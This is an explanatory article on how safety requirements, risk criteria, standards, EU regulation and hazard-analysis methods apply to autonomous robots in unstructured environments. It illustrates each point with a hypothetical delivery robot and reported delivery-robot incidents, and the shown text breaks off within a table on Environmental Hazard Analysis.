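# How safety requirements shape the decisions of robots in unstructured environments

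## Safety requirements, autonomy and unstructured environments

A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a robot, or one part of it, must do or must never do to keep harm acceptably rare. Factory engineers have long written such requirements for machines that stand in one place and repeat the same motion. A robot that carries groceries along a pavement, works on a farm or digs a trench operates in an unstructured environment, one that nobody arranged for the robot and where nobody can list in advance everything it might encounter. The robot is also autonomous, meaning that it chooses its own actions, so the requirements must hold even for choices that no engineer has seen it make.

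### From harm to requirement

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish for people who draft standards. It defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that society does not tolerate, so a safe machine still carries some risk. Because people can misread the word "safety", the guide recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

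The examples that follow use a hypothetical delivery robot, whose specifications don't come from any real product. It weighs 35 kg, has a top speed of 1.5 m/s (a brisk walk), brakes at 1.0 m/s² and takes 0.5 s to react before it starts braking. It uses pavements and signalled crossings.

Suppose the hazard is a 35 kg robot moving among people, and the harm is a pedestrian's broken hip. ISO/IEC split the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For this robot, these are how much of the day it spends near people, how often someone steps in front of it, and whether that person can get out of the way. An adult who is looking usually can, but a toddler or someone using a walking frame may not be able to.

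A safety goal limits that risk by requiring that the robot not injure pedestrians by running into them more often than a stated rate. Nobody can test directly before launch whether a robot meets such a goal. For a goal of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that collecting the statistics would mean running unverified machines for a long time. Engineers instead use the goal to derive statements about the robot and its parts.

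One such statement is that the robot shall stop before touching a person standing in its path. At top speed the robot travels 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m before the brakes act and another 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.0) = 1.125 m while braking, for a total of 1.875 m. The sensors and their software shall therefore detect a standing person at a distance of 1.875 m or more, which a tester can check by putting a dummy on the pavement. This distance is a minimum, since wet paving may weaken the braking, and a person walking towards the robot closes part of the gap during the two seconds it takes to stop.

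Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Building Safer Robots*, describe the same chain for robots in people's homes. The analyst identifies a hazard, works out its consequences, estimates the risk, and writes a requirement to reduce it. The requirement might call for extra sensors, padding or different behaviour; removing the function altogether is usually the last resort. They sort each risk into one of four classes by frequency and severity, and the two worst classes trigger a requirement. Frequency is the weakest part of the method. They assigned the classes by judgement and experience, and they concede that the probability of a hazard is harder to identify in more complex surroundings, and this complexity defines an unstructured environment.

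The chain also depends on a complete list of harms, and it is easy to draw the list too narrowly. An analysis confined to pedestrians in the robot's path would include the injury alleged by a woman in Tempe, Arizona, but would miss injuries to people elsewhere, such as bus passengers. The woman is suing the delivery company Starship Technologies over a robot that she says knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

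### Deciding without a human

A welding arm on an assembly line can run all day without anyone touching it, but Leahy and colleagues call such a machine automated rather than autonomous, because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it does, including its decisions. Traditionally, a barrier protects people from the machine. Woodman and colleagues add that designers often simplify the surroundings to suit the machine, so that it can run into fewer things. Designers cannot simplify a home in this way, let alone a public street.

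ISO/IEC rank the ways of reducing risk: first an inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A pavement robot can be light, slow and rounded, which helps with the first. But guards cannot be put around its working area, and passers-by will not have read its instructions. Much of the remaining risk reduction therefore depends on the robot's decisions.

Engineers describe how a robot chooses its actions as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) sets out this cycle. Sensors collect data about the surroundings. Software combines these data with other information, such as a map, to build a model of the surroundings. It uses the model to select a response, which the motors carry out. The surroundings change, and the cycle starts again.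 "Understand" and "decide" here are labels for stages of computation. Likewise, "belief state" means the current contents of the model, which may differ from the actual surroundings.

Osborne and colleagues distinguish understanding from deciding. Answering "Is there an object in the path of the vehicle?" is part of understanding, while choosing what to do about the object is part of deciding. If the invented robot detects a bin bag on the pavement, it has reached a decision point, a moment when it must choose between actions. It can keep going, slow down, steer round the bag or stop.

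Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, admit that errors of understanding and errors of decision can be hard to tell apart. They keep the distinction because a wrong understanding is only a possible cause of harm, while the decision determines whether the outcome is safe. A robot that fails to detect the bag but stops for some other reason does not hit it, whereas a robot that detects the bag and drives on does. Doing nothing also counts as a decision. In their medical example, an automatic device reads a patient's vital signs correctly but does not increase the medication, and the delay in treatment causes the harm. Similarly, a delivery robot could cause harm by stopping halfway across a road.

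In older systems, a human operator was part of this cycle. The operator read the instruments, assessed the situation and made the decision, or at least oversaw it. Where software made the decision, it followed rules that engineers had fixed at design time. Osborne and colleagues see two losses when both arrangements disappear. The first is the operator's ability to handle surprises using general knowledge of the world. A person in an office expects that somebody may come round a blind corner and that a wet floor is slippery, but a robot's makers have to build in such expectations. The second is the institutional means of ensuring safe decisions through training, procedures and supervision. Ensuring them becomes an engineering problem that the methods of safety engineering had never dealt with so directly.

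Their remark that machine intelligence is too narrow to cope with unanticipated situations was a judgement about the machines of 2022. However capable the software is, its makers still have to show that it decides safely in situations they did not foresee. Leahy and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Engineers usually check a robot against a model of its surroundings, but they can't model features that nobody knows about. The robot may even create such features by changing the surroundings it moves through.

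### Harm without a broken part

If a brake cable on the invented robot snaps, the robot could roll into someone. Functional safety aims to prevent this kind of accident. For cars, it means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. But the robot could also hit a child when every part works as its maker specified, if its camera cannot pick out the child's grey coat at dusk. In that case nothing has malfunctioned, but the robot is not capable enough to operate safely on the street.

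The car industry calls the second problem a "functional insufficiency". ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies. There are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the designers asked for. For example, if they never mentioned a certain uncommon road sign, the car cannot respond to it properly. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either may have no effect for years until some feature of a situation, called a triggering condition, activates it. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

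Engineers guard against broken parts by adding spare components and fault detection, but a second camera of the same type would be no better at seeing the grey coat. For this kind of failure, designers have to improve the sensing, rewrite the specification, restrict where and when the robot operates, or test it in many more situations to find the triggering conditions before the public encounters them. ISO also notes that ISO 26262, the older standard for functional safety in cars, assumes that the intended function is safe. A maker could therefore satisfy that standard in full and still sell a car that harms people while working as intended.

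The Tallinn crash appears to belong here. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship, which operated the robot, blamed the robot's misreading of the signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle lights. If the company's explanation is right, the robot decided to cross because it misread the signal, and an inspection for faulty components would have found none.

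The 2022 standard covers road vehicles, not pavement robots. The idea carries over easily to pavement robots, but their makers cannot cite the standard as if it covered them.

### From excavators to service robots

Engineers first met these problems on building sites. In the early 1990s, a team at Lancaster University was building LUCIE, a computer-controlled excavator that could swing its arm and cab through a full circle at up to 1.5 radians per second. A fence kept the public off the site, but no barrier separated the machine from the people working beside it. In *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots*, Seward, Bradley and Margrave (1994) argued that regulators could no longer lay down simple rules for safe behaviour in such machines. The developer would have to prove reasonable safety with a "safety argument", much like today's safety case. By their standard, the robot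 should cause no more accidents than a similar excavator with a human driver, though they acknowledged that good data on existing machines were scarce.

They then went through the three standard methods of hazard analysis and found each one wanting:

- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design with guide words such as "more" or "less" to find dangerous deviations. The method came from the chemical industry and suited existing technology better than new machines.
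- Failure mode, effect and criticality analysis (FMECA) lists the ways each component can fail and ranks them. It finds accidents that arise from failures but not accidents that arise from incorrect requirements.
- Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its causes, so somebody has to have thought of the accident already.

The complaint about FMECA describes essentially the same gap that ISO's standard for road vehicles was meant to fill 28 years later. Seward and colleagues proposed combining all three methods, starting from a list of possible consequences such as crushing or electrocution, but they offered this as a basis for future work and did not report testing it. Their glossary, which is still useful, separates primary hazards, which come from the energy in the robot, from secondary hazards, which arise when the robot acts on something else, such as by knocking over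 a container of toxic material. The passengers in the Tallinn bus fell because of something close to a secondary hazard.

By 2012 attention had moved to indoor settings. Woodman and colleagues, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, observed that analysts had good methods for hazards in hardware, software and interfaces, but that hazards from people and surroundings had received little attention in robotics. People dim the lights, shut a door or leave a toolbox on the floor without thinking about the robot in the room. A standard for personal care robots followed in February 2014, according to DIN's *Robotics*. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting approval and covers commercial as well as personal robots.

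### The eight stages of SACE

The fullest public map of the work is SACE, from the University of York. Its first issue came out in July 2022, and the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published version 1.1 on 27 July 2026. Hawkins and colleagues divide the job into eight stages:

1. Operating context assurance: state what the robot does by itself, the operating domain (the places and conditions in which its makers claim it is safe), and the scenarios it will meet there.
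2. Hazardous scenarios identification: find the combinations of task, surroundings and decision that can lead to harm, such as entering a crossing as a bus approaches.
3. Safe operating concept assurance: write safety requirements for the robot as a whole, in terms of behaviour that an outsider could observe.
4. Safety requirements assurance: pass those requirements down to subsystems and components, level by level, without losing their intent.
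5. Design assurance: justify the claim that the design can meet the requirements, including the case where a part fails or something unexpected turns up.
6. Hazardous failures management: look for dangers that the chosen design itself brings in, such as a camera that works poorly in low sun.
7. Out of context operation assurance: make sure that the robot recognises when it is leaving its operating domain, and give it a fallback, a way of keeping risk low when it cannot safely carry on.
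8. Verification assurance: produce evidence, by testing, simulation or mathematical proof, that the robot meets its requirements.

The stages do not always run in order. A design review in stage 5 may reveal a hazard missed in stage 2, and the team then returns to stage 2 and works forward again. Each stage also contributes to the safety case, the structured argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use and environment.

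SACE is designed to supplement an ordinary safety process. It deliberately covers only work done before the robot goes into service, and only one robot at a time, leaving aside the extra problems of robots that collaborate. Separate guidance covers components that rely on machine learning. SACE sets out what a careful team should do, but its examples are illustrations rather than trials, so they don't show that teams who follow it have fewer accidents. It also assumes an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", which someone must supply before a team can finish stage 3.

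## Setting the safety goals

Measurements of a robot cannot determine how safe it has to be, and SACE leaves its users to define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues explain why this is difficult. People may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from the same machine with an operator. Autonomy also brings new risks, which someone must weigh against the injuries it might prevent. The definition raises ethical questions as well, and each industry has its own laws.

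Leaving all this outside the method is reasonable, because although an engineer can estimate how many people a robot will hurt, the people who share the pavement with it should have a say in whether that number is acceptable. A team that picks its own threshold late in a project will also be tempted to pick whatever the robot already achieves. The SACE template for a safety case does include a place to argue that the chosen definition is acceptable. That argument can draw on four kinds of criteria.

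### Criteria for acceptable risk

British safety law requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 delivery robots seriously injures one person a year, and a better camera would halve the injuries for £100 per robot per year. The company would pay £100,000 a year to prevent half an injury, or £200,000 per injury prevented. Few people would call that grossly disproportionate, so the company should fit the camera. If the camera cost £10,000 per robot per year, each injury prevented would cost £20 million, and the company could probably refuse.

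ALARP is attractive because it keeps requiring improvement. When good cameras get cheaper, for example, a robot without one is no longer acceptable. But ALARP gives testers no figure to check, and on its own it would allow a dangerous robot if making it safer were expensive enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines it with an upper limit. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is normally unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it.

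Another option is to require the robot to be at least as safe as a person doing the same job, the criterion Seward and colleagues chose for their excavator in 1994. It is easy to explain, and it stops people from demanding perfection of a machine that is already safer than what it replaces. But the result depends on which person the robot is compared with. A delivery robot could easily be safer than a courier in a van, who sometimes puts someone in hospital, and much more dangerous than a courier on foot, who almost never does. The total number of injuries can also hide a change in who gets hurt. If robots spare some cyclists whom vans would have hit, but knock over people with walking frames, injuries may fall overall while one group is worse off. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that direct comparison is a good test, since people may judge risks from robots and from humans differently.

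A fixed numerical limit, such as one serious injury per 10 million crossings, avoids the argument about which human to compare the robot with. Engineers can also divide it among the parts of the robot, which they cannot do with "as low as reasonably practicable". But a limit per crossing allows more injuries as the fleet grows. The fleet of 1,000 robots would meet this limit with one serious injury a year, while a fleet of 100,000 would meet it with 100, and a town might reasonably object to that. A limit on the yearly risk to each resident would instead require each crossing to be safer as the fleet grew. A numerical limit can also look more exact than it is, because everything that connects it to the robot's behaviour may rest on guesses.

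These criteria work better together than alone. A sensible approach for a pavement robot is to set a numerical limit on risk, reduce the risk below that limit as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP), and compare the limit with the risk from human couriers to check that it is not absurd.

### Limits on contact

The fourth criterion limits the force and pressure a robot may exert on a person in any single contact, however rare such contact is. It comes from factories where robot arms work beside people without a fence. IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machinery safety, distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand, and the person cannot pull it free. In transient contact, the robot only pushes the person, who can move away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and tools, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

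ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO 10218-2, 2025) includes most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066 (2016). The older document capped the clamping force on a lower leg at 130 newtons, roughly the weight of 13 kg. At 1.5 m/s, the invented 35 kg robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × 35 × 1.5², or about 39 joules. If it pins someone's leg against a wall, its padding has to absorb that energy, which equals force times distance. Even padding that pushes back with a constant force would have to be 39 ÷ 130 = 0.30 m deep. At 0.5 m/s, the energy is only 4.4 joules, and 0.034 m is enough. The force limit therefore also limits the robot's speed, at least near walls and doorways where it could trap someone.

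Contact limits are useful because a technician can check them with a force gauge in an afternoon, without waiting for accident statistics. However, a push far below the limit could make a frail person fall and break a hip. The limits also don't cover harm without contact, as in Tallinn, where the robot never touched the bus passengers who fell.

The limits also assume an adult body, because ISO wrote the 2025 standard for workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. The standard lists the contact limits in an annex as information, not as requirements. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an impact that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones. ISO's 2024 draft for service robots requires designers to consider whether the figures in two of the standards it relies on, including the one on how fast people approach machines, suit elderly people and children. Better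 data may come from DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project that began in June 2025 on thresholds for contact between people and machines.

### Which rules apply to which robot

A maker might hope to take the whole safety goal from a published standard. The standards divide robots mainly by where they work and who can get near them:

- Industrial robots fall under ISO 10218, both parts of which ISO published in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) deals with the robot itself, and Part 2 with its installation for a job. ISO excludes service robots, consumer products and places open to the public from Part 2. It also leaves out the hazards of driving around when someone mounts an arm on a mobile base.
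- Driverless industrial trucks, such as the machines that move pallets round a warehouse, fall under ISO 3691-4, in its 2023 edition. For other mobile robots in industry, ISO has only a working draft.
- Service robots fall under ISO 13482. ISO registered the final draft of the new edition for approval on 24 July 2025, but it had not replaced the 2014 edition by September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).
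- Legged and self-balancing robots have no finished standard of their own. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, or ISO 25785-1, is a committee draft, an earlier stage than a final draft. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

Robots that can fall over when they lose power need separate treatment, because an emergency stop that simply cuts the power may create a new hazard. Le Fil Robotique notes that the same humanoid can be subject to different standards depending on its job. Sárosi's 2025 review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards. ISO is preparing *Robotics — Safety requirements* as a common base for industrial and service robots, but it was still a working draft in April 2026.

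The invented delivery robot fits badly into this scheme. It works among the public, so ISO 10218 does not apply. The ISO draft for service robots excludes self-driving cargo carriers, which have a separate standard, IEC 63281-2-2. A robot that carries groceries is probably such a carrier. The draft also contains no requirements for robots in road traffic, so even a maker who followed it exactly would not learn how often the robot may wrongly enter a crossing.

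Standards are usually voluntary, but the law is binding. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 governs most robots until 19 January 2027. The Machinery Regulation replaces it the next day, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, warns in *The new machinery regulation is published* that there is no transition period.

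The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) mentions machines that can operate in unstructured environments, such as construction sites. According to CEMA, new rules require autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisor function that lets a person oversee it from a distance, and either a defined working area or a means of detecting obstacles. A pavement robot will have to rely on obstacle detection.

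To sell a robot, the maker must show that it meets the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. An outside body must do the assessment for six categories of product, including, according to the European Parliament's summary, safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A maker that follows a standard the EU has recognised for this purpose is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The essential requirements are qualitative and do not include a tolerable number of injuries.

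Rules specific to AI are changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, by August 2028 according to Ståhl and Romani's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026). Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that until then the software that stops a forklift from hitting someone will have no AI-specific legal requirements to meet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the same change as an end to overlapping rules.

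Part of the union's complaint is overstated. The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI inside other regulated products will not apply until 2 August 2028 either, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* adds that the essential requirements apply in the meantime, and that makers may use standards written for the AI Act. But in October 2026 only one of those standards for high-risk systems existed, and it concerned quality management. Ståhl and Romani have a stronger case when they ask whether the transfer will weaken the safeguards, because nobody has yet seen the new text.

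### From risk to required reliability

Standards give much more definite guidance on how reliable a safety function must be. A safety function is something the control system does to prevent harm, such as stopping the robot when a scanner detects somebody too close. ISO's 2024 draft for service robots follows two general standards: ISO 13849, which grades reliability in performance levels from a to e, and IEC 62061, which uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 3. Both scales are based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour of operation.

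| Performance level | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 330,000 | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

To find the level a function needs, the analyst asks whether the injury it prevents would be slight or serious and lasting, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether avoiding the harm is possible or scarcely possible. In ISO 13849, the starting level is a for a slight injury and c for a serious one. Frequent exposure raises the level by one, and so does poor avoidability. The draft for service robots derives a required level from severity, probability of occurrence and avoidance in much the same way.

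The function that stops the hypothetical robot in front of a pedestrian must meet level d if the pedestrian can step aside, because a collision could break a hip and the robot spends all day among people. If the analyst considers a toddler or someone using a walking frame, who could hardly ever avoid the robot, the requirement rises to level e, which is about ten times stricter. The maker could buy better components or make the robot slow down near people. If a slow robot could do no more than bruise anyone it hit, the injury would count as slight and level c would be enough.

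A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working ten hours a day, runs for 3.65 million hours a year. Across that fleet, the stopping function would fail dangerously between three and four times a year at the weak end of level d, and about once in three years at the weak end of level e. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because no pedestrian would be in the way at the time.

These rates cover only broken parts, such as a dead scanner or a stuck relay, and not wrong judgements by working equipment, such as the misread signal that Starship blames for the Tallinn crash. The decision to enter a crossing therefore needs its own target.

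### The target for crossings

Suppose the maker and the city agree on a goal of at most one serious injury per 10 million crossings. A wrong entry means that the robot drives onto the crossing when it should have waited, because the light is red or a vehicle is too close. Most wrong entries hurt nobody, since drivers brake or the road happens to be empty. If one wrong entry in 100 seriously injures someone, the permitted rate is the goal divided by that chance:

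(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 100,000

Wrong entries must therefore stay below 1 in 100,000 crossings. At 27 crossings a day, a single robot could make a wrong entry about once every ten years. The fleet of 1,000 could make 100 a year, one of which would seriously injure somebody. Demonstrating a rate this low takes a very large number of trial crossings.

The target depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 100:

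| Chance that a wrong entry seriously injures someone | Wrong entries must stay below |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million crossings |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 crossings |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 crossings |

The robot's task becomes a hundred times easier from the top row to the bottom, although the robot itself is the same. The assumption is also hard to check, because a careful company will have few wrong entries to learn from. Even if it had recorded 100 wrong entries with no injuries, the true chance of injury per wrong entry could still be 3 in 100, since a run like that would then happen about 5% of the time (0.97^100). A cautious analyst would therefore use 3 in 100, which would tighten the limit to 1 in 300,000.

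Two further choices can tighten the limit on wrong entries. The goal counts injured people, and one wrong entry can injure several if it involves a bus full of standing passengers. If each harmful entry seriously injured two people on average, the limit would be 1 in 200,000. The calculation also assigns the whole allowance to wrong entries, but a robot that breaks down halfway across the road can cause an injury too. Reserving half the allowance for such cases would, by itself, also lower the limit to 1 in 200,000. The worked example keeps the limit at 1 in 100,000, which is correct only if there is an average of one serious injury per 100 wrong entries and nothing else uses up the allowance.

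An average of 1 in 100 can also include streets with very different risks. Suppose nine tenths of the crossings are on quiet roads, where 1 wrong entry in 1,000 causes a serious injury, and one tenth are on busy bus routes, where 1 in 10 does. If the robot is equally likely to err at both, the average is close to 1 in 100, but the busy crossings produce more than 90% of the injuries. A robot that avoids them could meet the same goal with a wrong entry in every 10,000 crossings. The detour would reduce injuries about as much as a tenfold improvement in reading traffic lights, although a longer route may add some crossings.

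## Describing the surroundings and finding the hazards in them

A robot's operating domain is the set of places and conditions in which a company claims the robot is safe. A company that keeps its robots away from busy bus routes, for example, has changed their operating domain. Hazard analysts work from the description of that domain, so their analysis will probably omit anything the description leaves out.

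### What to list

Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, argue that analysts need to know what the robot does by itself and what situations it will go through, as well as what its surroundings are like. For example, a driverless shuttle might run between an airport terminal and the car parks with a laser scanner on the front. How much a scanner failure matters depends on whether the shuttle has to cross junctions, what else is on the road, and whether it is raining hard.

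The car industry usually calls the domain the "operational design domain", but people disagree on what the phrase means. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions. One covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, and another covers only the domain in which it can operate safely. An icy street fits the first definition but may not fit the second. Anyone judging a safety case should check which definition the maker has used.

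Osborne and Hawkins begin with the robot's operating hours, how long it runs, and any areas the customer has put off limits. They then describe weather, light and sound, followed by objects, which they divide into those that move and those that don't. A first draft for the invented delivery robot might describe it as working ten hours a day, in daylight and after dark, on pavements and signalled crossings, among people, animals, vehicles and street furniture.

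The description should also state which tasks the robot relies on people to do. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot that carries packages but relies on a person to load them safely. If a pavement robot relies on remote staff when it gets stuck, its makers should record that too, including who moves it if it stops in the middle of a road.

### How finely to describe it

The description of an office robot's surroundings has to give the material of the doors, because a laser scanner may not detect a translucent one, as Hawkins and colleagues point out. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they want separate entries for children and adults, who differ in ways that matter for safety. For example, a child is easier to miss behind a litter bin and more likely to run out from behind it.

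The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) reports that pavement robots in cities such as Chicago and Valence ran into bus shelters and shattered the glass panels, though nobody was hurt. The entry is an AI-generated summary that attributes the crashes to the robots' navigation, but it doesn't establish that their sensors missed the glass. Even so, a careful analyst would now list glass shelters separately from solid ones.

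Each feature added to a description multiplies the number of combinations to test. Ten features that can each take two values, such as wet or dry ground, have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. With five values each, they have 5^10, or almost 10 million, and simulating each of those for one minute, one after another, would take more than 18 years. Engineers can instead test every pair of values, which takes only a few dozen runs, but they may then miss a danger that arises only when three conditions occur together. The Tallinn accident may have been such a case, since the operator blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals.

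Osborne and Hawkins's second objection to listing everything is that most of the list would have no bearing on safety. An analyst would record people's height, age, clothing and headgear, and would distinguish a plain cabinet from a chair on castors. This detail could also lead the makers to build abilities that the robot doesn't need, or to overfit its recognition software, so that the software works well on its training examples and badly on anything else.

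One approach is to start with a coarse description and add detail when a safety analysis calls for it. For example, the description at first only needs to mention that moisture may be present. Once the team has chosen the tyres and the camera, it can ask whether the robot will skid on a wet floor and whether drops on the lens will spoil the image. It may never matter whether the water came from rain or a spilled drink. Each design decision starts another round of describing, analysing and writing requirements.

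This saves a great deal of effort, but an analyst will only ask for more detail where somebody already suspects that it matters. For example, "signalled crossing" looks like a complete entry until someone wonders what is behind the signal. Osborne and Hawkins put the approach forward for review and illustrated it with a package-carrying robot they were still developing, so it's hard to say how often a team following it would overlook something important.

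### From objects to events

A list of objects also leaves out time. Hawkins and colleagues therefore distinguish a scene, which is a snapshot, from a scenario, which is a series of scenes linked by actions and events. In one of their examples, a robot and an office worker approach the same corner of a corridor from opposite directions, and a snapshot taken a few seconds before they meet would show nothing wrong.

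The analyst breaks each scenario into steps to find where the robot depends on its surroundings. For the invented robot crossing a road, the scenario could start when it reaches the kerb and end when it is on the far pavement. At some steps the robot needs information, which the analyst writes as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the signal green?", "Is a vehicle approaching?" and "Is there room on the far pavement?" Other steps are decision points, such as whether to enter the road or wait, and these need a separate analysis.

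Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for a city street. The worrying ones are those inside the domain but missing from the list, because the maker has claimed that the robot is safe throughout the domain without examining them. To find more of them, they recommend reviews by people with different kinds of experience, simulations that help reviewers understand each scenario correctly, and comparison with data from robots already in service. Comparison with service data is the most objective check, but it reveals an unlisted scenario only after a robot has had to deal with it.

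### Guidewords and failure modes

Once a team has a domain and some scenarios, it can start looking for hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), it first lists what passes between the system and the outside world, such as information, energy or mechanical force. It then applies a fixed set of guidewords to each item. The standard set has eleven, including "more", "reverse" and "late". The team discards the combinations that make no sense and writes down what the rest could lead to. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) compares this with civil aviation practice, where analysts instead ask what happens if each of the system's functions fails to operate, operates when it shouldn't, or gives misleading results.

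The University of York developed a version for software, called SHARD, with six guidewords. Applied to the part of the invented robot that reports the colour of a pedestrian signal, they give:

| Guideword | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Omission | It reports nothing |
| Commission | It reports a signal where there is none |
| Early | It reports green before the signal changes |
| Late | It still reports green after the signal has turned red |
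| Coarse | It reports a colour that the signal cannot show |
| Subtle | It reports green when the signal is red |

A simple software check can catch a coarse error because the value is impossible. A subtle error is more dangerous because "green" is an ordinary answer. The exercise takes only a few minutes and leads to the error that Starship describes in Tallinn, but the team still has to work out what might cause that error on a particular street and who would get hurt.

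Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) usually comes later, once there is a detailed design. For each way a part can fail, the analyst records the possible causes, the effect and whether the robot can recover. The method suits hardware best, but analysts have extended it to human error.

One of the projects that Dogramadzi and colleagues describe applied this hazard analysis to a robot that works in rubble after a disaster. A rescue worker drives the robot by remote control while it searches for survivors, and the robot later helps clear debris from people who are lightly trapped. In one failure the team analysed, the robot's obstacle avoidance stops it from going where the operator sends it. The cause could be a faulty range sensor or an operator who doesn't fully understand the situation. The team rated this failure as marginal. They rated a dead camera as critical, because the robot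 cannot recover from it without a repair. They also noticed that a tired rescuer might hand the robot a piece of rubble too big for its gripper, so the robot needs software to assess each piece before taking it.

The next step was to draw fault trees, which trace each failure back to combinations of causes. The trees were useful for this, but assigning probabilities to the causes was much harder. Manufacturers publish failure rates for hardware, but these may not hold in a disaster area, and rates for software and tired rescuers are even harder to find. Anyone who needs to show that a robot meets a target such as 1 wrong entry in 100,000 crossings will have the same difficulty.

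Both methods cover the outside world to some extent, but they start from the robot's functions or parts, and the analyst has to supply everything else from memory and imagination.

### The robot waiter at Bristol

Dogramadzi and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory analysed a robot waiter that existed only as a design on paper. When a customer ordered a drink, the robot would fetch it from the bar and bring it to the table. In six sessions between April and June 2011, the team applied the SHARD guidewords to the waiter's tasks. The work was slow, so they covered only part of the design.

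The sessions produced sensible requirements. The robot should have proximity sensors on its arm because the arm might drive into the bar, and a separate pressure sensor because a cup might slip out of a weak grip. But the discussion kept moving away from the guidewords. A robot waiter that crosses the room too fast could hit a chair or a child, and the team couldn't judge how serious that was without knowing what was in the room. The guidewords never prompted them to ask, and the only outside objects that came up were those the task already involved.

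Dogramadzi and colleagues divided a robot's interactions with its surroundings into two kinds. Mission interactions are part of the job, such as picking up a cup. Non-mission interactions are everything else that could foreseeably happen while the robot is there, such as a dog walking in front of it. They concluded that coping with non-mission interactions may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do. An automatic train can ignore most such interactions because fences and staff prevent them.

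Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in earlier work by others. The RobuWalker, a robotic walking aid, can drive itself across a room to a seated person. Its published hazard analysis covered normal operation but recorded no hazards from unrelated things in the room. A HAZOP of a therapeutic robot for disabled children considered only the planned tasks. They warn that a neat set of guidewords can make an analysis look complete when it isn't. An incomplete analysis is also a legal problem, because a British manufacturer may have to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen a harm.

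### Surveying the surroundings

Their answer was Environmental Hazard Analysis, which starts with a survey of everything the robot might meet, whether or not it has anything to do with the job. A list of named objects would never end, so the survey uses broad categories. The examples in the last column, for a robot on a farm, are invented:

| Category | What to look for | On a farm |
|---|---|---|
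| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else in the background | A field, mud, a ditch, fog |
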